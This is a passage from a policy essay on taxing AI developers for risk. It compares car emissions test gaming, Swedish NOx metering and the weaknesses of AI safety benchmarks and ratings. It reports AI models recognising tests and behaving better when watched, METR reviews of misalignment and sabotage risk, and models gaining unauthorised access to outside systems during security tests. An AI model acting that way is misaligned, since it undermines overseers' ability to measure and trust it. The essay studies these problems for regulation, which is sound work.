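Developer A gains 24 million by improving its score by one point under the ordinary refund, and 40 million under the new one. The treasury must contribute 200 million because the change multiplies the largest developer's net result by a larger factor than the others'. If A scored 60 and the others scored 30, 40 and 50, the treasury would gain 200 million. With four equal shares, the payments would balance exactly, whatever the scores.

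Billing the developers for the shortfall would partly bring back the original problem, because each developer's score affects the size of the shortfall. The government could instead announce in advance that it would keep 5% of all refunds, which in this example would raise 220 million, slightly more than the shortfall. A reserve like the Swedish agency's could also carry surpluses into later years, but it would run out if the largest developer was always the safest.

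Comparing developers only with their rivals also makes sabotage more profitable. If A can add one point to B's score, it gains about 13 million instead of 8 million. For the same reason, sharing a safety method costs a developer more. Developers could still agree to stay equally bad, since those with equal shares still gain nothing from the levy if they all improve by the same amount.

The comparison also has to be fair. Shleifer's method can adjust for differences between firms if the regulator can observe them. A developer whose model anyone can download might ask for a more lenient comparison than one that keeps its model on its own servers, and the regulator would have to decide whether to adjust for that difference or count it as part of the risk.

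### A fixed rebate instead

Fischer prefers a fixed rebate when firms have large shares. If the government announced a rebate per unit of output in advance, a developer's own score wouldn't affect it, so the charge would keep its full strength. But the government would have to forecast scores and bear any losses from a wrong forecast, as France and New Zealand did.

Firms may also expect the rebate to change. If the government lowers next year's rebate to recover this year's loss, a large developer knows that improving now will reduce its later refunds. The government could avoid this by committing to rebates for several years, but it would then risk a larger deficit.

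Tradable credits have this problem too. They work like a fixed rebate only if no firm can influence the credit price. In a market with five developers, the main buyer could buy fewer credits to lower the price, or the main seller could sell fewer to raise it.

### Revenue, usage or compute

A developer's share depends on what the levy counts as output. The table uses invented shares for four developers with different businesses to show how much of the charge each would face under an ordinary refund.

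| Developer | Revenue: share → incentive | Usage: share → incentive | Compute: share → incentive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sells tools to businesses | 45% → 55% | 15% → 85% | 20% → 80% |
| Runs a popular chatbot | 35% → 65% | 50% → 50% | 25% → 75% |
| Owns many data centers | 15% → 85% | 30% → 70% | 45% → 55% |
| Small developer | 5% → 95% | 5% → 95% | 10% → 90% |

Each measure gives the weakest incentive to the developer that leads on it. A refund based on usage gives the popular chatbot's owner only half the incentive, although faults in its model would affect the most people. A refund based on compute also halves the incentive for the owner of the data centers, although that developer may be able to train the most powerful models. Revenue is the better choice if the main danger comes from a model that earns little, but it would weaken the incentive for a developer that sells dangerous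 abilities to a few businesses at high prices.

Adding companies to the levy wouldn't strengthen incentives much unless the new companies were large. If 50 small companies joined and together produced 10% of the new total, a developer's 40% share would fall to 36%, and its incentive would rise only from 60% to 64% of the charge. The regulator would have to score 50 more companies.

If the levy compared each developer only with its rivals, all four would gain the full charge for each unit of risk they removed, whichever measure the levy used. The measure would still determine how much each developer received, so the developers would have just as much reason to lobby over it.

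## What happens when the test differs from real use: car emissions

France's feebate was based on each car's official CO2 figure, which a laboratory measures before the model goes on sale. From 2007, taxes and standards across Europe came to depend on such figures. Over the next decade, the figures became a worse and worse guide to what cars emit on the road.

### How a laboratory rates a car

In an emissions test, a professional driver takes the car through a fixed series of speeds and accelerations on rollers, which work like a treadmill. Testers collect the exhaust and use it to calculate fuel consumption and CO2 per kilometre. Until 2017, Europe used the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) procedure, and carmakers paid the outside firms that ran the tests.

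The NEDC rules gave carmakers a lot of freedom in preparing the test car. According to *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019), carmakers removed optional equipment to make the car lighter, took off side mirrors and roof racks, taped over seams in the bodywork and over-inflated the tyres. They could also tune the engine to run especially well at the test speeds. American rules specify the test car's setup in much more detail.

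In September 2017 the EU began to replace the NEDC with the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which is meant to be closer to real driving. The new test applied to new models first and to all new cars a year later.

### The gap between the laboratory and the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) has tracked the difference between official and on-road CO2 emissions for over a decade. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, report that cars registered in 2001 emitted about 4% more on the road than their official figures, and cars registered in 2016 emitted about 37% more.

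Reynaert and Sallee link this growth to policy. They used records of 24 million fill-ups by 266,000 drivers from a Dutch fuel-card company, whose customers enter their car's mileage each time they fill up. The gap was about 12% for the oldest models and almost 55% for those released in 2014. Most of the increase came after 2007, when the EU announced its emissions standard for carmakers. No carmaker met the standard at that time, and if carmakers had changed nothing, fines would have averaged 1,250 euros per car.

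Most of these drivers had company cars, which tend to have a larger gap than private ones, so the gap may be smaller across the whole market. The growth in the gap is harder to dismiss, because it appeared at every large carmaker and remained when the two economists adjusted for traffic conditions, annual mileage and the mix of models. They call the evidence suggestive, but can think of no other plausible cause. They estimate that about 65% of the official improvement in fuel economy since the policies began was false.

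The new test helped at first. Among cars registered in 2018, drivers' reports to a German website show a gap of 30% against the NEDC figure but only 8% against the WLTP figure. By 2023 the WLTP gap on the same website had grown to 12%.

Since 2021 new cars with engines have also had to carry a meter that records fuel use and distance travelled. Díaz and colleagues analysed readings from about 8 million cars and found a gap of 18% for cars registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023, excluding plug-in hybrids. The website's figures are probably lower because its users mostly own their cars.

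| New cars in the EU | Change in official CO2 per km | Change on the road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All, 2009–2020 (NEDC) | −26% | −12% |
| All, 2018–2023 (WLTP) | −28% | −15% |
| Excluding zero-emission cars, 2018–2023 | −16% | −1% |

Nearly all the real progress since 2018 therefore came from people buying electric cars. Plug-in hybrids, which the last row includes, account for part of the progress that appeared only in tests.

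### Plug-in hybrids and the wrong guess about drivers

A plug-in hybrid can run on a battery or on an engine. The laboratory measures both, and the official figure combines them:

official CO2 = electric share × CO2 on the battery + (1 − electric share) × CO2 on the engine

The electric share, which regulators call the utility factor, is an assumption about how people drive. In *Good on Paper*, the pseudonymous analyst LeRaffl (2026) describes a car that emits almost nothing on the battery and 160 grams per kilometre on the engine. Its official figure is 40 grams if the formula assumes that people drive it electrically 75% of the time, and 120 grams if it assumes 25%.

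An analysis reported in the Irish Examiner's *Plug-in hybrids pollute almost as much as petrol cars, report finds* found that drivers of plug-in hybrids covered 27% of their distance in electric mode, while the EU's official figures assumed 84%. Many owners rarely plug their cars in.

| Plug-in hybrids registered in | Road emissions above the official figure |
| --- | --- |
| 2021 | 265% |
| 2022 | 323% |
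| 2023 | 401% |

The latest meter readings show an even wider gap. The campaign group Transport & Environment reports in *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* that plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 emitted 145 grams per kilometre on the road and 24 in the official test. Their road emissions were only 14% lower than the 169 grams from ordinary petrol and diesel cars. The official average had fallen by 4 grams in a year, while road emissions had risen by 7. The official formula assumes more electric driving for cars with a longer electric range, so a bigger battery lowers the official figure even if the owner never charges it.

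The EU lowered the assumed electric share in 2025 and planned another cut for 29 November 2026. The day before that cut was due, the European Commission proposed postponing it until 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres. According to Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026), the Commission said the delay would give carmakers time to invest in better plug-in hybrids. Member states or the European Parliament can still object, and a technical committee is due to vote on 8 December.

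The delay is worth a lot of money because a carmaker that exceeds its EU target pays 95 euros per excess gram for every car it sells. If 100,000 of a company's million cars are plug-in hybrids, rating them at 24 grams instead of 145 lowers its average by about 12 grams, which could save it up to 1.15 billion euros a year in fines.

### Tuning, cheating and error

Volkswagen broke the law, whereas taping over a seam was legal and a plug-in hybrid's figure can be wrong without anyone breaking a rule. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software, known as a defeat device, that recognised the laboratory test and made the pollution controls work fully only then. On the road, the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. The scandal broke in 2015 after an analysis by the ICCT (Clean Energy Wire, 2024).

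The Volkswagen case concerned nitrogen oxides, so it does not explain the gap in CO2 between the test and real use. Punishing cheats would have done little to close that gap, because the rules allowed much of what caused it. Regulators can stop manufacturers from legally tuning cars to the test by specifying the test more tightly, but correcting a wrong assumption about drivers requires changing the formula.

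Carmakers also argue that some gap is unavoidable. Their European association, ACEA, told Euractiv that laboratory tests exist mainly to let customers compare cars, and that fuel use on the road depends on traffic, terrain, weather and driving style (*Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*, e-mc2.gr). This is a fair defence of a steady gap that is similar for every car, but it doesn't explain why the gap grew so much under the old test or why it is so much larger for plug-in hybrids.

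### Why car buyers may gain from gaming

Reynaert and Sallee show that buyers can benefit overall when a carmaker games its ratings to meet a standard, even though they pay more for fuel than the ratings led them to expect.

Suppose a standard forces a carmaker to fit equipment that costs 800 euros per car and saves the buyer 500 euros in fuel. If the carmaker passes on the full cost, the buyer loses 300 euros. If it games the test instead, the price and fuel use stay the same, so the buyer is no worse off than with the old car. But the label is false, and some people will be worse off because it led them to buy a car they would not otherwise have chosen.

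Without a standard, gaming the test only hurts buyers, because the carmaker has no compliance cost to avoid and can charge more for a car that people wrongly believe is efficient.

To compare these effects, the economists used sales in seven European countries to estimate what car buyers wanted, then simulated the Dutch market of 2007 with a standard that required each carmaker to cut its average emissions by 5%. When carmakers complied honestly by selling more of their efficient models, the median price rose by 1,860 euros. Gaming avoided much of this cost, and the benefit to buyers was about ten times the harm from misleading labels. The standard also roughly tripled what a single carmaker could gain by gaming while its competitors stayed honest.

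The result doesn't count effects on the climate, which gets no benefit from a false improvement. It also holds only if meeting the standard costs buyers more than it saves them. If the equipment cost 300 euros and saved 500, gaming would deprive buyers of a net gain of 200 euros. If false labels persuade more people to buy cars, emissions can end up higher than with no policy.

Under a feebate, gaming the emissions test lowers buyers' fees or raises their rebates at the treasury's expense. If the government then tightens the pivot point to balance the budget, the average buyer's gain disappears.

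### When gaming misdirects the money

If the pivot is the group's average, an error that is the same for every car doesn't change any payments, but unequal errors shift money toward the cars whose official figures understate their emissions most. Díaz and colleagues found that between 2021 and 2023, cars other than plug-in hybrids exceeded their official figures by an average of 9% at Toyota and 26% at Renault. These differences may come from the kinds of cars and drivers as well as from tuning. The table applies these percentages to two invented cars, with a pivot of 120 grams and a rate of 50 euros.

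| | Official CO2 (g/km) | Road CO2 (g/km) | Buyer receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Renault | 115 | 145 | 250 euros |
| Toyota | 120 | 131 | 0 |

A car that emits more on the road than another can still earn the rebate if it emits less in the official test. This problem is larger with plug-in hybrids in France. Malgouyres and colleagues note that the French fee covers them too. In 2026 the fee starts at an official figure of 108 grams of CO2 per kilometre. A petrol car that emits 145 grams on the road would have an official figure of about 122 and owe a fee, while the average plug-in hybrid with the same road emissions owes nothing.

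Yet a fee can keep its effect on real emissions even when carmakers game the test. Suppose each gram off the official figure saves a carmaker 50 euros per car. Tuning the car for the test can remove 20 grams at 5 euros per gram, and a better engine can remove another 10 at 30 euros per gram. The carmaker does both, because both cost less than the fee. But if a standard requires a cut of 20 grams, tuning is enough, and the carmaker has no reason to improve its engines.

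Reynaert and Sallee's model implies the same difference, as long as gaming does not make real improvements more expensive. This is an advantage of fees over tradable standards, although the government pays for false grams as well as real ones. A fee on the official figure does nothing to encourage improvements the test can't detect, such as persuading plug-in hybrid owners to charge their cars.

A tax on fuel avoids the problem, since drivers pay for what they burn whatever the laboratory measured.

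### What each remedy can catch

| Check | Specially prepared test car | Software that recognises the test | Wrong guess about drivers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat the laboratory test on an ordinary car | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Measure exhaust on the road | Catches it | Usually catches it | Misses it unless testers charge the car as owners do |
| Read the fuel meters in customers' cars | Shows the total gap | Catches it only if it affects fuel use | Catches it |

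Random checks on ordinary cars help guard against tampering with the test car, and the European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024) includes national checks of cars in service among its safeguards. Repeating the laboratory test on ordinary cars would not have exposed Volkswagen, because those cars would have passed it too. Road measurements exposed the company because the software behaved during them as it did for customers.

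Fuel meters have been the most useful check on CO2 because they record how much fuel millions of vehicles use in everyday driving. The European Environment Agency's latest dataset covers 9.9 million cars and vans. But the readings arrive late, since garages have collected many during servicing and only with the owner's consent. Díaz and colleagues had data for about 42% of the relevant cars registered in 2021 and only 13% of those registered in 2023. New models must now send their readings wirelessly, which should shorten the delay.

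Meter readings don't show whether high fuel use is due to the car or the driver. Most differences between drivers average out across many thousands of cars, but the cars of a brand that sells mainly to companies could still appear less efficient than they are. If money depended directly on the readings, carmakers would also have a reason to tamper with the meters, so the regulator would have to check the meters' accuracy.

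EU law already requires the Commission to study how to adjust carmakers' results from 2030 if the gap between test and real-world emissions keeps growing. Díaz and colleagues think this adjustment could start in 2027. Carmakers had time to lobby against the correction for plug-in hybrids after the meters revealed the problem. An automatic correction would give them less opportunity to do so.

None of this recovers the money governments have paid out. Buyers relied on an official number, so it would be unfair to take the rebates back from them. The carmaker would have to repay the money instead. But repayment alone is a weak deterrent. If a carmaker gains 1,000 euros per car by cheating and has a 20% chance of getting caught, it expects to repay only 200 euros per car. To make cheating unprofitable, it would have to pay more than 5,000 euros per car when caught.

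Recovery works better against deliberate cheating by one company than against tuning for the test by a whole industry. Reynaert and Sallee point out that American regulators could force Volkswagen's cars off the market quickly, but could hardly have done the same to most new cars. They suspect European carmakers felt safe gaming the test because their competitors were doing it too.

### When a gamed measure is still worth paying on

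A government can pay for a partly false improvement and still get good value if it knows roughly how much is real. If 65% of the improvement is false, a scheme that appears to cost 100 euros per tonne of CO2 avoided actually costs about 286, just below the 300 euros at which France values avoiding a tonne. For cars other than zero-emission ones, official emissions fell by 16% between 2018 and 2023, but real emissions fell by only 1%. At that ratio, the scheme would cost about 1,600 euros per tonne, and the money would be better spent elsewhere.

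Basing payments on a test measure therefore makes sense only if real improvements still change the measured result and someone regularly compares it with results outside the test. The errors must also be similar enough across participants, or well enough understood, that the money mostly goes to the better performers. European cars come reasonably close to meeting these conditions, except for plug-in hybrids. The conditions would be harder to meet for an AI levy, since nothing like a fuel meter records the risk a model creates after release, and some models behave differently when tested.

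## Can AI safety be measured as a pollutant can?

AI safety scores meet few of the conditions that make nitrogen oxides unusually easy to charge for. Nitrogen oxides are measured in kilograms, which can be added up across chimneys. Instruments can measure them continuously, and technicians can check the instruments against a gas of known concentration. Researchers know roughly how much harm the gases do, and if a meter fails, Swedish law provides a figure to base the charge on instead.

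### How Sweden checks its meters

A Swedish plant has to test its meter over a range of known gas concentrations at least once every three years, and no reading may be more than 4% off. The plant also checks the meter monthly and sometimes runs a second instrument alongside it. The Swedish Environmental Protection Agency's *Impact assessment of amendments to Regulations NFS 2016:13 on measuring equipment* (2025) proposes requiring the concentration test every year. Few meters fail it, but a failure casts doubt on all the readings since the last test.

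If a meter stops working, the plant can report one and a half times its readings under similar conditions for up to 1,440 hours a year. Beyond that, the legal default is 0.25 grams of nitrogen oxides per megajoule of fuel, about five times the average plant's rate. The table applies these rules to a clean plant that produces 100 GWh of useful energy, assuming it burns 110 GWh of fuel evenly over 8,000 hours.

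| | Emissions charged | Charge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meter works all year | 10,000 kg | 500,000 kronor |
| Meter fails for 1,440 hours | 10,900 kg | 545,000 kronor |
| No approved meter | 99,000 kg | 4,950,000 kronor |

A plant therefore gains by losing its readings only if its real emissions are far above normal. In 2024, according to Naturvårdsverket, 19 of the 288 plants broke the metering rules, mostly by neglecting the monthly checks. Calculated figures made up only about 79 of the 11,453 tonnes charged. They mattered more in 2018, when the agency rejected several companies' measurements and average emissions rose from 0.170 to 0.182 kilograms per MWh. The penalty figures used instead also increased the total to be refunded, so the refund rose for every plant.

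The amount a plant emits is only loosely linked to the harm it causes. Naturvårdsverket cites an estimate that air pollution, mainly nitrogen dioxide and particles, causes 6,700 early deaths a year in Sweden and costs society 168 billion kronor. A kilogram emitted in a city harms more people than one emitted in a forest, but the plant pays 50 kronor for either. A levy can still work as long as more of the measured quantity reliably means more harm.

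### Five scorers, one set of answers

AI safety has no kilogram. Developers mostly report results on benchmarks, which are sets of test prompts with a method for scoring the answers. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, compared five benchmarks that all take their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies. They gave each set of prompts to 13 openly available models, then had all five benchmarks' scorers judge the same answers. Each scorer is itself an AI model with written instructions. For one set of prompts, the results were:

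| Scorer | What it looks for | Answers judged unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any kind of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific, convincing answer | about 45% |
| HarmEval | An ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Help that breaks company policy | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | about 12% |

A regulator could deal with much of this by having the same scorer assess every developer, because an error common to all developers cancels out when the pivot is their average score.

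But the benchmarks also ranked the models differently, even after the researchers left out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which barely distinguished between models. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places, but those in the middle moved, and one model adapted for finance ranged over nine of the 13 places. The study covers small models, many of them modified by outsiders, so it may exaggerate the disagreement about frontier models. Still, frontier developers with similar safeguards might be as hard to separate as the models in the middle.

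The benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud and adult content, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate. A levy could start with the harms on which the benchmarks agree, though these may not be the harms that matter most.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem on a larger scale, with 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked models quite differently. Two tests of "bias" may cover different but equally real kinds of bias, so this disagreement does not prove that the benchmarks are bad. Stronger evidence of a problem is that model rankings on BBQ, a widely used bias test, resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than rankings on other bias tests. A levy that used BBQ might therefore pay developers for models that reason better.

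AI safety is hard to measure partly because many benchmarks lack an agreed definition of what they measure. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that only 38% of the safety benchmarks it reviewed base their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) suggests starting with a narrower property, such as a model's tendency to decline harmful requests. That would be easier to define and test, but a levy based on it would not cover theft, accidents and many other risks.

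### One good answer or sixteen

A boiler's meter can measure emissions whenever the boiler is running, but a benchmark only samples a model's behavior. *Humanity's First Exam*, a test by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google, shows how much the result depends on how the sample is scored. It contains 544 questions that are easy for people, in groups of four close variants. The researchers calculated how often a model would answer correctly on a single try, and how often it would get all 16 tries right if it answered each of the four variants in a group four times.

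| Model | Single try | All 16 tries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The gap between the top and bottom models in the table is 6.6 points by one count and 29.4 by the other. The table does not show results from a safety test, but a levy would face the same choice between measures. For harm that arises in ordinary use, such as bad medical advice, the single-try rate is the better measure because each wrong answer does about the same damage. But an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. If a safeguard blocks 98% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it will stop all 16 of 16 attempts only 72% of the time.

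The exam also counts a refusal as a failure, since its questions are harmless. Without refusals, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% instead of 63.0%. Refusing is the right answer on a test of harmful requests, so a levy that used only such tests would reward a developer for making its model refuse almost everything.

More frequent testing would bring AI closer to continuous metering. In early 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot assessment of risks inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). In its June progress report, METR (2026) argues that repeating such company-wide assessments is a much more promising way to judge misalignment than testing one model at its release. Misalignment is the risk that models pursue aims their developers did not intend. Repeated assessments would resemble regular inspections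 more than a meter, so they could fail to detect that a developer had removed a safeguard between visits.

### No reference gas

A technician can calibrate a chimney meter with a known gas, but nobody has an AI model whose risk is already known. The nearest equivalent is a model deliberately made unsafe. Khan and Hadfield-Menell included three models whose tendency to refuse had been removed, and two of them stayed among the four least safe in every ranking. The benchmarks can therefore detect a gross fault, but this is little evidence for a regulator that they can distinguish between two careful developers.

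Tests can also fail to measure how capable the strongest models are. In June, METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. A levy that charged more for dangerous abilities could undercharge the most capable model if it relied on a test like this. Staff surveys are another source of evidence about AI progress inside companies, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points to earlier research showing how hard it is to get calibrated answers from them.

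More seriously, some models can recognise a test and may behave better in it than in real use. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to do this, but an AI model may learn it without anyone intending it to. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR disagreed mainly about how reliably Anthropic's tests could detect misalignment, because the models' awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

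Usage records could reveal that a model behaves better in tests than in real use, as road measurements revealed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. But developers hold those records, and reading them raises privacy problems.

### Can a thorough review replace a score?

METR has also tried to judge risk from a developer's whole argument instead of a few test results. In its August report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought it was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would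 detect a higher risk.

Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples in that version that were missing from the public one led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone scoring Anthropic from public documents would therefore have given its monitoring too much credit.

The disagreement remains even with more access. For a separate review in November, Anthropic gave METR extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

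A levy would have to turn a verdict such as "low" into a sum of money. If "low" covered anything from a 0.1% to a 1% chance of a disaster costing 100 billion, the corrective tax would be between 100 million and 1 billion. METR's reasoning also matters for the rebate. If risk is low because a model is weak, the developer should owe little, but it has not earned a reward for its safeguards.

### How precise does a levy need to be?

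Some kinds of measurement error harm a levy much less than others. Suppose two developers have true risk scores of 60 and 65 points, so the first is safer. A test measures each score with a random error whose standard deviation is 5 points, so about two-thirds of its results fall within 5 points of the true score.

Under a straight-line feebate at 10 million per point, an error of 5 points changes a developer's bill by 50 million in one year. Errors in opposite directions cancel out over time, so a developer that is actually 5 points riskier than its rival pays 50 million more on average, as it should. Each point of improvement also saves it 10 million on average, however noisy the test is.

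Suppose the regulator instead gives a prize of 100 million to whichever developer scores better. The difference between the two results averages 5 points, and its standard deviation is the square root of 5² + 5², or about 7.1. The riskier developer therefore wins the prize about 24% of the time.

A prize would also give the most dangerous developer the least reason to improve. If the developer at 65 improves by one point, its chance of winning rises by about 4.6 percentage points, which is worth 4.6 million. A developer at 80 competing against the one at 60 would gain only about 0.1 million from the same improvement, because it would almost certainly still lose.

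Averaging five years of results cuts the chance of ranking the two developers wrongly from 24% to about 6%, but it cannot correct a bias. Suppose the riskier developer's model detects the test and scores 10 points too low every year, averaging 55 instead of 65. The developer then underpays by 100 million a year, and averaging makes a wrong ranking more likely, raising the chance from 76% with one year of results to 94% with five.

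Random error can turn into bias too. A developer that took the test five times and submitted only its best result would lower its score by almost 6 points on average. The regulator would have to fix the number of attempts in advance and count them all.

A 4% metering error is worth 20,000 kronor to Sweden's clean plant, whose net gain is 361,000. Random error in AI tests is larger, but a regulator can reduce it by paying for more questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the best model's margin of error was 1.5 points on the single-try score and 4.3 on the stricter count. The choice of scorer is a bigger problem. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study, replacing the scorer typically shifted a model's unsafe rate by a standard deviation of about 15 points, compared with 10 for replacing the prompts. Many published results also give no margin of error. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445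 benchmark papers, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### What happens to the work nobody measures

Even an accurate score can do harm if it covers only part of the job. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that paying people for a measured task draws effort away from unmeasured ones. In one of their examples, teachers paid by their pupils' test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. It can be best to weaken or remove the reward for the measured task.

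Suppose a developer pays a levy of 10 million for each point of its risk score. Each person who works on tested safeguards lowers both the score and the true risk by 0.5 points. Each person who studies how the model behaves outside tests lowers the true risk by 0.8 points but leaves the score unchanged. If the developer moves 30 people from this research to the tested safeguards, its score falls by 15 points and it saves 150 million. The true risk rises by 9 points, because the added safeguard work lowers it by 15 and the lost research raises it by 24.

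The result depends on measured and unmeasured work competing for the same people. If the developer instead moved the 30 people from making its models more powerful, the levy would do what its supporters want. The levy would also do little damage at a developer that had always neglected unmeasured work, because there would be hardly anyone to move off it. The danger is greatest for the most conscientious developers, because they already do useful work that no test measures.

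### Charging for what an auditor can check

A levy could charge developers according to their precautions rather than safety scores. Three of these precautions are relatively easy to audit, and some company ratings already include them.

| Precaution | What an auditor can check | What the levy would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protecting a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work | Who can copy the files, and whether hired attackers can steal them | Harm by authorised users or by the model itself |
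| Reporting incidents | How much of its records a developer searches, and how soon it reports what it finds | Harm that leaves no trace in the records |
| Outside testing | The testers' time, access and freedom to publish | Faults the testers cannot find |

A recent case at Anthropic shows why a levy should reward companies for searching for incidents instead of charging them for each one they find. In July the company disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed some relevant ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff came across the missed transcripts while assembling material for METR and found a fourth incident in them. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, used its own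 model to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

An auditor could test such searches by hiding invented incidents in a developer's records and counting how many the developer found. The invented incidents would work somewhat like Sweden's reference gas, although the developer might still miss kinds of incident that the auditor had not thought to invent.

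Outside testing needs an equally careful definition. METR (2026) had 10 working days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, and Anthropic could edit the text of the summary. METR had much more access for its November assessment of AI's effect on Anthropic's research, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A levy based only on whether outsiders had tested a model would treat both assessments alike. The rules would have to specify how much access testers need, and a regulator might have to see evidence that should be kept from competitors.

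Sweden's penalty figure would be easy to copy for AI audits. If a developer refused an audit or let one lapse, the regulator could charge it as though it had no precautions. Unlike a missing gas reading, a missing audit would not require an estimate of the result. Penalising a developer whose model recognises that it is being tested would be harder, because the regulator might never learn that the measurement had failed.

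A charge for failing to take precautions also requires less knowledge of the harm. If protecting a model's weights to an agreed standard costs 40 million a year, a charge of 50 million for not doing so gives every developer that can pay the charge a reason to comply, whatever the chance of theft. The regulator needs to know only that the protection is worth its cost, but if it is sure of that, it could require the protection by law. The levy is more useful where developers can keep improving beyond the legal minimum, for example by searching more of their records or giving testers longer access.

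The largest omission is the model's power. Two developers with identical precautions would pay the same even if one had trained a far more dangerous model. METR attributed Anthropic's low risk mainly to its models' limited abilities, so the risk could rise sharply as those abilities grow while a levy based on precautions stayed the same. The regulator could multiply the charge by the compute used in training. Leaving the most powerful models unprotected would then cost more, but the regulator would overcharge large models with few dangerous abilities and undercharge small ones with many.

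## Do published safety ratings of AI developers agree?

Several groups already score AI developers on their precautions or their openness, and a government could save years of work by basing a levy on one of these ratings. Only five developers appear in all three of the best-known ratings. The raters agree on which of the five is best and which is worst, but each ranks the other three in a different order.

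### Who rates whom, and on what

The broadest rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published twice a year by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. FLI collected evidence, most of it public, on nine companies under 37 indicators in six domains, including risk testing, current harms and governance. It also sent each company 35 questions, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered.

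Seven experts, most of them academics, then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. They could weight the indicators within a domain however they liked. FLI converted the grades to a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, averaged them for each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

SaferAI, another non-profit, rates only safety frameworks, the policies in which companies say how they will handle catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored each criterion and two others checked the result. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. SaferAI read only what the companies had published,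 so they did not have to take part. The median score was 18%, and a company that copied all its rivals' best practices would have reached 51%.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rates companies' openness by giving them one point for each of 100 items they disclose, from the water used in training to the names of outside risk testers. Two people scored every item separately, agreed 89% of the time, and settled the rest by discussion. The team, from Stanford and other universities, asked 23 companies to report on themselves. Seven did, or 30%, down from 74% a year earlier (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The team compiled reports on six others. Of the companies that declined, one said it was too busy and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer.

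### How far the rankings agree

The table shows every developer that at least two of the groups have scored. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, but its scores here are from its December 2025 paper.

| Developer | FLI, July 2026 (out of 4.3) | SaferAI, December 2025 | Transparency Index, December 2025 (out of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 35 |
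| Google | 2.01 | 20% | 41 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 31 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | 14 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | – | 26 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | – | 32 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | – | 18 |
| Amazon | – | 18% | 39 |

A rank correlation is 1 if two raters put the companies in the same order, around 0 if their orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

| Raters | Five developers in all three | Every developer both raters cover |
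| --- | --- | --- |
| FLI and SaferAI | 0.9 | 0.9 (5 developers) |
| FLI and Transparency Index | 0.9 | 0.79 (8 developers) |
| SaferAI and Transparency Index | 0.7 | 0.54 (6 developers) |

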